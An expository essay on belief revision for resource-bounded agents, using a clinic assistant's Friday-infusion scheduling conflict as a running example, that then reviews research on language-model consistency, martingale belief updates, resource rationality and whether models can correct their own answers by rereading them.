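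Each repair removes one statement and leaves two that are consistent with each other, so neither consistency nor the rule of giving up as little as possible favours one repair over another. Delgrande and Peppas make the general point that choosing which beliefs to discard is not a purely logical problem.

When new information seems to contradict an old belief, sometimes neither is wrong. In her doctoral thesis, *Resource Bounded Belief Revision* (2000), Wassermann gives the example of a bookshop whose database lists John Smith's date of birth as 20/2/67. The shop then receives an order from a John Smith born on 20/2/76. It could keep the old date or replace it, but both dates could be correct if there are two customers called John Smith.

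A second conflict can give a reason to suspect one statement more than the others. Suppose the clinic also needs an infusion nurse, and the nurse's calendar shows her away on Friday. Now the draft belongs to two contradictory kernels, and removing it repairs both. If the assistant keeps the draft, it must give up one of the two other statements in each kernel, which it can do in four ways. The draft now looks more likely to be wrong, but the rota and the nurse's calendar might both be copies of last year's schedule, in which case one old mistake produced both conflicts.

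An agent can also decide in advance which statements to give up first. Wassermann does this for finding faults in machines, where an engineer would give up the assumption that a part works before giving up the description of what a working part does. A clinic could have its assistant give up its drafts first in the same way, but the assistant would then reject every correct draft that conflicted with an outdated rota.

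### Explicit, active and provisional beliefs

The agent still has to search the whole base to find every contradictory kernel. Wassermann aimed to describe agents with limited time and memory, building on Cherniak's and Harman's informal accounts. Her 1998 report *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*, which has the same title as the thesis, classifies beliefs in three ways. A belief may be explicit, meaning the agent has stored it, or only follow from stored beliefs. It may be active, meaning the agent is using it now, or inactive. The agent may fully accept it or hold it provisionally.

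An agent can change the status of a belief through a small set of basic operations. A review of the journal article *Resource bounded belief revision* lists half a dozen. In the clinic example, the process might go as follows. The draft starts out active and provisional. The assistant retrieves the leaflet and the rota, which makes these explicit beliefs active. It can then infer that there is no infusion on Friday, which was only implicit before. This conflicts with the draft, so the assistant either rejects the draft or accepts it and gives up something else. Finally, it stores the result and turns to another question, and the leaflet and the rota become inactive again.

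If the assistant accepts the draft because it never retrieved the rota, we can say that its belief in the rota was explicit but inactive, like Smith's belief that a match can ignite gasoline. AGM doesn't distinguish active from inactive beliefs, because all of an AGM agent's beliefs are equally available to it. Wassermann's framework can represent agents with different capacities by giving them different operations, and she shows that several existing theories of belief change are special cases of her framework.

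### Following links from the new information

The agent still needs a way to decide what to retrieve. *On Structured Belief Bases* (Wassermann, 1998) arranges beliefs in a graph, with a link between any two that are related. *Local Diagnosis* links the simple claims that the statements are about. The agent starts from the claims in the new information, moves to their neighbours, then to the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. It stops when it has followed every path to its end or has run out of time or memory. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm because it has a result to return whenever it stops.

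Wassermann tries the algorithm on a circuit with eleven components. Each component has two statements describing how it behaves when it works and one assuming that it works, so there are 33 statements in all. An engineer observes that two signals, C and F, are both off. One component should turn on a signal E whenever C is off, and another should turn on F whenever E is on, so at least one of them must have failed. Starting from C and F, the algorithm retrieves three components, which involve nine of the 33 statements. One of the three is unrelated to the fault, but the agent finds the same two suspects it would have found by checking the whole circuit.

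A circuit's wiring shows which claims are related, but a clinic's files have no equivalent. Suppose the assistant links any two statements that share a term. One step from the Friday infusion takes it to the leaflet, which mentions infusions, and to the rota, which mentions Fridays, but also to Friday's lunch menu. If it ignores weekdays, it avoids the menu but reaches only the leaflet in the first step. It needs a second step to reach the rota, which, like the leaflet, mentions Dr Rao. If it has time for only one step, it misses the conflict.

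### A contradiction about the car park

Suppose the clinic's files also contain two statements that have nothing to do with infusions:

- (d) The car park is open on Sundays.
- (e) The car park is not open on Sundays.

In classical logic, these imply that Dr Rao is an astronaut. (d) implies that either the car park is open on Sundays or Dr Rao is an astronaut. But (e) rules out the first, which leaves the second. People don't reason like this, and a useful assistant shouldn't either.

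Hansson and Wassermann's theory of local change prevents this by dividing the belief base into compartments. An earlier version, Wassermann and Hansson's *Local Change* (1999), starts from the observation that an agent can hold a very large number of beliefs but uses only a few at a time. Parsia quotes their exact definition of a compartment. To find the compartment for a claim, the agent collects every kernel that implies the claim and every kernel that implies its negation. It discards any of these that are contradictory kernels and puts the remaining statements together. If Ker(B, A) is the set of kernels in B that imply A, and ⊥ is a contradiction, the compartment is

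c(A, B) = the union of all the sets in (Ker(B, A) ∪ Ker(B, ¬A)) \ Ker(B, ⊥)

If A is a logical truth or a contradiction, the compartment is empty. For the claim that the clinic gives an infusion on Friday, the kernels are as follows.

| Sentence implied | Kernels |
|---|---|
| There is an infusion on Friday | {c} and {d, e} |
| There is no infusion on Friday | {a, b} and {d, e} |
| A contradiction | {a, b, c} and {d, e} |

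Discarding {d, e} leaves {c} and {a, b}, so the compartment consists of (a), (b) and (c). The assistant can apply semi-revision within that compartment and choose among the three repairs without deciding when the car park is open. If it had to make the whole base consistent, it would also have to give up (d) or (e), which would double the number of minimal repairs to six. The assistant also no longer concludes that Dr Rao is an astronaut. Only contradictory kernels imply that claim, so its compartment is empty.

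This formalizes Harman's advice to isolate a contradiction that one can't yet resolve. An awkward consequence is that a stored statement that contradicts itself, such as "Dr Rao is and isn't on site on Friday", never enters any compartment, because it is a contradictory kernel by itself. The assistant would leave it out even when checking whether Dr Rao is on site.

Parsia objects that compartments depend on which claim the agent is considering, so they don't reveal how its beliefs are organised by topic. This matters for his aim of understanding topics, but less for an agent checking a draft, because the draft supplies the claim.

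Finding the kernels is a bigger problem, because the agent has to work out which stored statements imply the claim, and they could be anywhere in the base. Parsia thinks this is practical in many logics, since finding kernels is about as hard as ordinary reasoning, but he adds that compartments don't make that reasoning easier. So the exact definition limits what the agent has to repair but not what it has to search. Wassermann's links do limit the search, but an agent following them may reach irrelevant statements or stop before reaching important ones.

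### Using a simpler logic

Alechina and colleagues save work by restricting what the agent can infer. Their agent has a set of rules of the form "if these claims hold, so does that one" and a working memory that contains only simple claims and their negations. It detects an inconsistency only when a claim and its negation are both in working memory. For each claim, it records the rules and other claims that led to it.

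In the clinic, the working memory starts with "there is an infusion on Friday" and "Dr Rao is not on site on Friday". The leaflet supplies the rule "if there is an infusion on Friday, Dr Rao is on site on Friday". The agent applies the rule and adds "Dr Rao is on site on Friday", which conflicts with the rota. If it removes this claim, it also follows the record back to the Friday infusion and removes that, because otherwise it could derive the claim again.

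Contraction takes time proportional to kr + n, where r is the number of rules, k is the largest number of conditions in any rule, and n is the number of claims in working memory. With 1,000 rules of up to three conditions and 10,000 claims, that is 13,000 steps, up to a constant factor. The operation still satisfies every basic AGM postulate for contraction except recovery. Finding the smallest possible set of claims to remove would take exponential time.

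The agent therefore chooses what to remove by giving each observation a quality score, for instance a higher one for something it saw than for something it heard. An argument gets the score of its weakest premise, and a claim gets the score of the best argument for it. If the rota has a higher score than the draft, the agent rejects the draft, because "Dr Rao is on site on Friday" gets the draft's lower score. The method doesn't determine the observations' scores, so they have to come from another source.

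The agent also misses some things that people find obvious. It can't revise its rules, so if the leaflet is wrong, it will have to treat the rota or the draft as wrong instead. It can also apply a rule only forwards, so without a draft, it can't conclude from "Dr Rao is not on site on Friday" and the leaflet's rule that there is no infusion on Friday.

### Levels of belief

*A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) lets the agent reason in any direction but limits how far it goes. The agent's beliefs have levels, starting at 0. At level 0 it believes what it has stored and a few simple consequences. At level k it also believes what it can derive in k rounds of resolution, a rule that combines "p or q" with "not p or s" to give "q or s". In each round the agent combines every pair of statements to which the rule applies.

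In this logic the leaflet becomes "there is no infusion on Friday, or Dr Rao is on site on Friday". At level 0 the agent believes this and the rota but draws no conclusion from them. At level 1, after one round of resolution, it also believes "there is no infusion on Friday". If the draft is in the base as well, at level 1 the agent believes both that there is an infusion on Friday and that there isn't. A second round combines these into an outright contradiction, so at level 2 it believes everything.

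Every consequence of the stored statements appears at some level. The time needed to reach any fixed level grows only polynomially with the size of the base, provided the individual statements are short. The polynomial can still have a high degree, because in the worst case each round roughly squares the number of statements.

The agent also has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs at its current level and below, but it can't foresee the results of more reasoning. At level 0, it has no belief about whether it will reach "no infusion on Friday" at level 1. It can't even rule out that it will eventually believe a contradiction.

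Lakemeyer and Levesque then consider an agent whose beliefs are guaranteed to be consistent. Suppose it has stored only the leaflet and the rota. It can now believe at level 0 that it will never believe at level 1 that there is a Friday infusion. This is true only because the two documents rule out a Friday infusion, and an ordinary agent has to work that out. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that the same holds for anything that follows from the stored statements, however long the derivation. The guarantee therefore forces the agent to do complete logical reasoning at level 0, so the method is no longer fast.

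### Conflicts between compartments

These last two theories reduce the computation needed for reasoning, but they don't specify what an agent with a small memory should load into it. The rule-based agent can compare only what is in its working memory, and the levels apply to the whole base. If the clinic's files don't all fit, the assistant first needs a measure of relevance to choose which ones to load.

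The logician Rohit Parikh proposed calling two groups of beliefs independent if the agent can express them in separate vocabularies. Delgrande and Peppas give an example where this fails. An agent believes that Alice and Bob were both at a party, then learns that Alice wasn't there. It should go on believing that Bob was there if he and Alice are strangers, but not if they are a couple who go everywhere together. Parikh's test treats the two beliefs as independent in both cases, because they have no terms in common.

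In a richer language the test has the opposite problem, because it links unrelated things. A bird somewhere in Canada has nothing to do with Plato, but an agent that can work out that Plato isn't a bird must have some chain of terms connecting them. Delgrande and Peppas conclude that relevance has to come from knowledge of the subject. In their theory, someone has to give the agent statements such as "at this party, whether Alice came is independent of whether Bob came" before the revision starts.

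An agent that uses fixed compartments can overlook a conflict between them. Parikh and Samir Chopra proposed two ways to revise beliefs in compartments that may overlap. In one, each compartment takes in only the part of the new information expressible in its own vocabulary. Suppose the clinic's assistant keeps the Friday appointment in one compartment and the rota in another, and then receives the leaflet. The leaflet's rule connects infusions with Dr Rao but implies nothing about either alone, so neither compartment changes and the assistant loses the rule.

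In the other method, the assistant first merges all the compartments that share a term with the new information, so it would find this conflict, but it could miss others. For example, the leaflet and the rota might already be in separate compartments when the assistant adds its draft answer, "there is an infusion on Friday", as new information. The leaflet's compartment mentions infusions, so the assistant revises it and concludes that Dr Rao will be on site on Friday. The rota's compartment mentions Dr Rao but not infusions, so the assistant leaves it alone, even though it implies that she won't be there. To notice the contradiction, the assistant would also have to check every other compartment that mentions Dr Rao, and it would need some way to decide when to stop.

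## How far do theories of limited agents apply to language models?

Cherniak and Wassermann describe agents that store many beliefs but reason with only a few at a time. A clinic's AI assistant seems roughly similar. The text in its context window resembles active beliefs, the files outside it resemble explicit beliefs that it isn't using, and its weights resemble long-term memory. Each comparison is inexact in ways that affect how well the assistant can check its answers.

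### Text in the window

In theories of limited agents, an agent reasons with its active beliefs. Text in a language model's context window is more like material to consult than like active beliefs, because the model may ignore it or disagree with it. If a patient writes "Dr Rao works on Fridays now", the sentence is in the window whether or not the model accepts it.

A context window can also hold far more than human short-term memory. Six statements make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so a person who has all six in mind has a fair chance of noticing a conflict. If a statement takes 20 tokens, a million-token window holds 50,000 statements, which make about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion groups of three. Cherniak would doubt that Jones understood two equations if Jones had both in mind and still couldn't combine them. We can't draw the same conclusion about a model that fails to combine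 two sentences 400 pages apart.

Corrections also work differently in a context window. When a nurse tells the assistant that the rota is out of date, her message adds to the text but doesn't delete the rota. In AGM's terms this is closer to expansion than to revision, and the model has to work out which statement to rely on each time it uses them. The advantage is that a conversation usually shows who supplied each statement. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of theories of belief change, points out that AGM has no way to mark where a belief came from, although an agent often needs to know this to decide which belief to give up.

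### Files outside the window

If a model's beliefs are the claims it asserts consistently when asked in different ways, a model with no access to the rota has no belief about Dr Rao's Friday schedule. With a search tool, the same model might answer correctly every time. So the explicit belief, if there is one, belongs to the system made up of the model, search tool and files.

A folder of files differs from a belief base because Wassermann's agent accepts the statements in its base, at least provisionally. A clinic's files may include last year's rota, a rejected proposal and a patient's complaint, and nobody accepts all of them as true. Someone has to decide which documents the assistant should trust before it can revise its beliefs.

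### What the weights contribute

In Cherniak's account, a stored belief affects reasoning only after the person recalls it. A language model uses its weights to compute every token, so its training affects how it reads the leaflet even if it never states what it learned. For example, if clinics in its training text often gave infusions on Fridays, the model may assign the Friday answer a higher probability. That assumption would not be written anywhere in the window, so a reviewer could not check it against the rota.

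A correction in the context window also leaves the weights unchanged. The next patient's conversation starts with the same weights, so the model may repeat the mistake unless the application has saved a note. To change the weights, developers have to train the model further or edit it directly.

### Should a language model be consistent?

A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such things arational. They argue that some language models are arational too, but that others ought to have consistent beliefs. Their argument has six steps:

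1. Consistency is a requirement on beliefs, so it applies to a model only if the model has beliefs. They assume that a model's internal states can represent the world, which other researchers dispute.
2. A belief is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does.
3. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict text. Its internal states are defective if they make its predictions worse, but not simply because they are false. A false picture of the world might even predict the text more efficiently.
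4. A model with only this training therefore has no beliefs. Its training text is also full of contradictions, so there is no reason to require consistency of it.
5. Developers can make truth a further goal. They can reward truthful answers, connect the model to the world through a camera, or choose training text because it is true.
6. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model whose internal states aim at truth ought to be consistent.

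Developers train most chat assistants on human ratings after pre-training. If those ratings reward truthfulness, the clinic's assistant ought to be consistent.

One objection to the third step is that a state can be a belief even if it exists because it serves some purpose other than truth. Evolution presumably shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet we say that people's beliefs aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the fifth step, since human raters can reward only what they think is true. They leave open how closely a belief must be connected to truth.

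They also extend the argument to degrees of belief, or credences. To measure a model's credence in a claim p, they ask, "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways the model could agree, as(p), and all the ways it could disagree, ds(p). They ignore other replies, such as a refusal to answer, so the credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.7 in "Dr Rao is on site on Friday" and 0.5 in "Dr Rao is not on site on Friday". These should add up to 1. One way to score credences is to square the distance of each from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add the results, so lower scores are better. The model scores 0.34 if Dr Rao is there and 0.74 if she isn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would score 0.32 or 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always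 be replaced by ones that score better whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model that aims at truth should follow those laws.

### Can a model learn from evidence?

So far, this concerns beliefs held at one time. The usual rule for changing credences over time is Bayesian conditionalization, under which an agent that learns E should then believe p as strongly as it previously believed p on the assumption that E was true.

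Hofweber and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't yet apply to language models because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for them. People get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others. Language models have no perception, and training one on pictures from comic books wouldn't give it any. Engineers can change a model's beliefs by training or editing it, but the model isn't then responding to reasons. However its beliefs change, they should still be consistent afterwards.

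The argument has a gap, because they count communication as a source of evidence for people but don't explain why a user's message can't be evidence for a model. The argument is weaker still for 2026 systems, which can use tools and keep notes. When the clinic's assistant looks up an appointment, the result depends on what the staff have entered, so it is connected to events at the clinic in a way that a comic book isn't. The assistant can change its answer without an engineer's help and save a note for later conversations.

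It seems reasonable to ask a system made up of a model, tools and notes to revise its beliefs on evidence, but the requirement applies to the whole system. If the application saves new evidence in a note but doesn't load that note next time, the model will answer as it did before. If it loads the note alongside an older one that contradicts it, the system has stored the evidence but hasn't finished revising its beliefs.

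### Small models trained on controlled text

When a model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or accurately reproducing contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models on text whose consistency the experimenters control. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had already tried something similar with 60 small models.

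Betz and Richardson invented a language that could state only the order of two objects out of 200, such as "a comes before b". For each model, they simulated 15 authors, who together produced 100,000 texts. Each author was consistent and agreed with the others about the order of some objects, but could disagree about the rest. To measure a model's belief, the researchers hid the word for the relation and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "before".

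The models were inconsistent even though every author was consistent. Betz and Richardson think this is because a model learns each sentence separately, which can produce a voting paradox. Suppose three authors put three objects in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. If a model's belief in each sentence matches the share of authors who agree with it, its beliefs will be circular. Betz and Richardson required the belief that A comes before C to be at least as strong as the product of the beliefs that A comes before B and that B comes before C. In this example, the product is 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, but the belief that A comes before C is only 1/3, or about 0.33. Some of their models broke this rule in more than 15% of cases.

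They then had the models generate texts from their strongest beliefs and train on these texts, mixed with some of the original text. After 300 steps the beliefs were much more consistent. Next they introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. The models came to believe the new sentence fully and adjusted related beliefs, mostly without becoming less consistent. But the models followed the Bayesian rule only roughly, and similar runs could turn out very differently.

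When Betz and Richardson trained the models on their old beliefs and the new sentence, but without the self-generated texts, one group of inconsistency measures more than quadrupled. So adding a true statement may not be enough to keep a model's beliefs consistent if the model doesn't also work out what else has to change.

Another result shows that a model's weights can limit the effect of the text in a prompt. When statements in the prompt implied a conclusion, the model should have treated that conclusion as certain. It fell short mainly when it had rated the conclusion very unlikely before it was given those statements.

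These are early results from tiny models in an artificial language, and they involve repeated changes to the weights. They show that a network can spread a correction through its beliefs when it is trained on the correction's consequences. An assistant that reads a correction during a conversation does not get this training.

### Does answering again change a model's mind?

The Bayesian rule has a consequence that researchers can test without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the assistant gives Friday a probability of 60% but can predict that, on average, it will say 70% after thinking for longer. Then it should already say 70%. It may still change its mind, but it shouldn't be able to predict in which direction. A sequence of beliefs with this feature has the martingale property. If θₙ stands for the model's probabilities after it has given n answers, A₁ to Aₙ, then for every later step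 k,

E[θₙ₊ₖ | A₁, …, Aₙ] = θₙ

where E is the average over all the ways the sequence could continue. This is a reasonable standard for a limited agent because it doesn't require the agent to see every consequence immediately.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and OLMo-3-7B, from 2025, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one text. Each time, the model had its earlier answers in context but received no new evidence. The researchers read the exact probability of each option from the model.

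On CSQA, a commonsense test, Llama's average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. This early drift violates the martingale property. The later stability is necessary for the property but doesn't prove it, because an average can stay constant while individual sequences still move predictably. The drift shrank when Kim and colleagues began with five "seed" answers that the model had given independently to the plain question. It shrank further when they also trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

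The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent on CSQA, a science test called AI2-ARC and a general knowledge test called TinyMMLU.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers after five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Extra training and five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

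Without seed answers, the model's beliefs settled but were much less accurate than its first direct answer. The unusual instruction to draw 100 letters at random from the model's own probabilities may be partly responsible. Adding seed answers brought accuracy back to the level of the first direct answer, but hardly above it.

With both the extra training and five seed answers, Llama's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on all three tests than when it answered directly. On CSQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.7 to 6.7 percentage points. But with only one seed answer, the gap on AI2-ARC grew from 12.5 to 19.4 points. Kim and colleagues stress that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true.

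In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning strengthens a model's first opinion. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 questions about future events, disputed opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Another model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a claim. The researchers then measured how well the current belief predicted the next change. A score of zero fits the martingale property, and a positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

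When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. For disputed opinions, the score averaged 0.103 per step. At that rate, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up on average by about 0.02 more than one that starts at 0.6. Telling the model to think critically made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

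Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the positive scores, because they would tend to push the score below zero. But a model may also state a view more cautiously at first than it actually holds it, which would produce a positive score without any bias in its reasoning. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, so the pattern doesn't seem harmless there. He and colleagues didn't establish the same link for paper reviews.

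### Do models reason more where it helps?

A limited agent also has to decide how much effort to put into a question. Psychologists call an agent resource-rational if it best balances the expected benefit of thinking against the resources it uses. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for this balance in four models, two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

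Their puzzles resemble this problem. A clinic has 16 staff, and two of them determine whether infusions go ahead. A manager has a record of who was there each day and whether the clinic gave infusions. To find the two, she can check the 120 possible pairs one at a time against every day. Or she can go through the days one at a time, crossing off the pairs each one rules out, but then she has to keep track of the remaining pairs.

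Suppose eight staff were present on a day with infusions. If infusions require both members of the pair, 28 pairs remain possible. If they require exactly one of the two, a rule logicians call XOR, 64 remain. You can therefore rule out pairs faster under the first rule.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,000 such puzzles with 3 to 16 candidates and used another language model to classify the strategies. The models usually checked one pair at a time when there were few candidates and switched to crossing off pairs as the number grew. They switched less often under XOR, and the Qwen models hardly did so at all. DeepSeek R1, which was trained specifically for reasoning, wrote more when there were more candidates or more days, and wrote most for XOR and its opposite. It stayed almost perfectly accurate, whereas DeepSeek V3 did worse on those two rules as the puzzles grew. When V3 had to answer without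 reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance or zero.

Hu and colleagues see this as resource rationality that developed without any reward for saving effort. The results show that the models adapt to the puzzle, but showing that they choose well would also require measuring how each model does with the other strategy on the same puzzle. A model may write a longer answer to a bigger puzzle just because its method takes more steps. Hu and colleagues also suggest that models may write more because they can't otherwise keep track of intermediate results.

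### What the theories predict for self-critique

Extra reasoning could help in Hu and colleagues' puzzles because the prompt contained everything the model needed, but it can't make up for a missing rota at the clinic. The theories therefore predict that the information the system selects limits which mistakes a review can catch.

A researcher could test this by giving a model the same draft with and without the rota. If the model misses the conflict even with the rota in its context window, the researcher could add a linking question like Hoek's, "Will Dr Rao be on site for the next infusion?" If the model then catches the conflict, it was able to make the inference but hadn't brought the right statements together.

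The theories also predict that checking a text in parts will miss some conflicts between distant parts. Suppose nine documents establish that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carmen, and so on down to a tenth person, Jo. A tenth document records that Jo is taller than Ann. Any nine of the ten documents are consistent, so a model with room for only nine will approve every batch. But if it reads the first nine and writes down "Ann is taller than Jo", it can compare that note with the tenth document and find the contradiction. It must choose that conclusion from the 36 comparisons that the nine documents imply but don't state, before it has seen the document that makes it important.

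## Can a model find its own errors by rereading its answer?

The clinic's assistant might catch the Friday mistake by rereading its answer with both the leaflet and the rota in its context window. Early reports on this kind of rereading, called intrinsic self-correction, were encouraging, but part of the improvement came from experimenters using the correct answers to guide the revisions.

### The basic loop

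A developer can have a model critique and revise its answer repeatedly. Two methods from 2023 made this loop popular. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes feedback on its own output, revises the output, and repeats both steps. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed at a task writes a note about what went wrong, and the system gives it the note for its next attempt. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, notes that Reflexion worked well on tasks such as writing code, where the model can get clear external feedback.

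A Reflexion agent reviews its work after receiving feedback that its attempt failed. For code, that feedback can come from running the program. A patient's question can't be tested this way, and in question-answering experiments the feedback often came from the answer key.

### How answer keys inflated the early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments with and without the answer key. When they used the key, the loop stopped as soon as the model had the right answer. Otherwise, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models of that time, after at most two rounds of revision. GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts.

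| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When the model revises only the answers that are wrong according to the answer key, its score can't fall, because it never changes a right answer. The score can also rise by luck. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had picked at random from the options it hadn't tried, it would have fixed half of those errors in two rounds and scored 87.9%. So most of the actual rise to 89.7% could have happened without any skill at finding errors.

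Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They add that many wrong options in CommonSenseQA look relevant, so asking a model to look for errors may push it towards a wrong option.

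A weak first prompt can also make revision look better than it is. Self-Refine reported that revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that involves writing text that includes a list of given concepts. But its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

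Revision also takes extra computation that a developer could use in other ways. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each GSM8K problem for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and gave 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024). *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey as confirming that models can't correct their reasoning without external feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) credits it with separating kinds of evaluation that researchers had often treated as one.

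Some researchers still use answer keys when they study intrinsic self-correction. Zhou tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, would do better if it had to fill in a form about its mistake, choosing one of five error types and writing a rule for next time. An evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the model filled in the form only if its answer was wrong. The experiment tests how the model responds to being told it was wrong, so it can't show whether the model would have noticed the mistake by itself.

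The form didn't help. On 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 38% with the form and 50% with free-text reflection, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The comparison favours free text somewhat, because Zhou had chosen 55 of the questions from those that free-text reflection had already solved. But the model's notes were also poor. In 96 of its 100 first diagnoses, it identified formatting as the fault, and on 58 questions it kept reporting the same fault until it ran out of attempts.

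### Counting the answers fixed and broken

Revision can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Suppose a is the share of first answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. As Zhang shows, the change in accuracy is then

(1 − a) × f − a × b

If 80% of a model's first answers are right and revision fixes 20% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises by 4 points. If revision also breaks 6% of the right answers, that takes away 4.8 points, for a net loss of 0.8 points. Accuracy falls even though the fix rate is more than three times the break rate, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

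Revision raises accuracy only if b is less than f × (1 − a) / a. The table gives this limit for a model that fixes 20% of its errors.

| First answers that are right | Highest break rate before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

A more accurate model therefore has to spoil a much smaller share of its right answers to gain from rereading, even if it fixes the same share of its wrong ones. In Zhang's results, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, each fixed 35% of their errors. The smaller model turned 19.1% of its right answers into wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The larger model spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points, because 89.3% of its first answers were right.

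We shouldn't read too much into the smaller model's gain. A score of 17.4% is very low for grade-school maths, and Zhang shows that the rules for extracting an answer from the model's text can change the result considerably.

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, none with more than 123 billion parameters. Revision lowered accuracy in nearly half of the combinations of model and test (39 of 82): 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. Huang and colleagues' finding that revision always lowered accuracy therefore doesn't hold in general.

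### Comparing models with people

Tao and colleagues gave crowdworkers and language models the same tasks, then let both revise their answers without any new information. In one task, they chose which of four explanations best matched a given answer to a maths question. In another, they answered questions about the order of events. In a third, they read film reviews and guessed each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The table shows first and revised scores for the average crowdworker and three of the five main models.

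| | Maths explanations, % right | Order of events, % right | Film ratings, mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 | 2.431 → 1.997 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 | 1.594 → 2.058 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 | 1.760 → 2.021 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 | 1.786 → 1.937 |

The maths task gives the fairest comparison because the people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at almost the same level. The people then gained five points, while Claude lost more than one. On the film ratings, the people started further from the truth, so they had more room to improve. They may also have benefited from practice or extra time on each item.

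To test whether seeing the earlier answer affected the new one, Tao and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing it. They repeated both versions ten times. Seeing the earlier answer made the film ratings worse for all five models. On the other two tasks, it had no significant effect in eight of the ten combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were both for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost two points on the maths task and gained 1.8 on the order of events. That gain contradicts Tao and colleagues' statement that they found no significant improvement anywhere.

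The instructions caused part of the drop in accuracy on the film ratings. The model had to agree or disagree with an earlier answer that the prompt presented as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed fewer ratings, and accuracy still fell, but by less.

The main models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tried the maths task on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which are newer but still older than GPT-6 Astra. After revision, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. These small losses on one task are weak evidence about how today's leading models would do.

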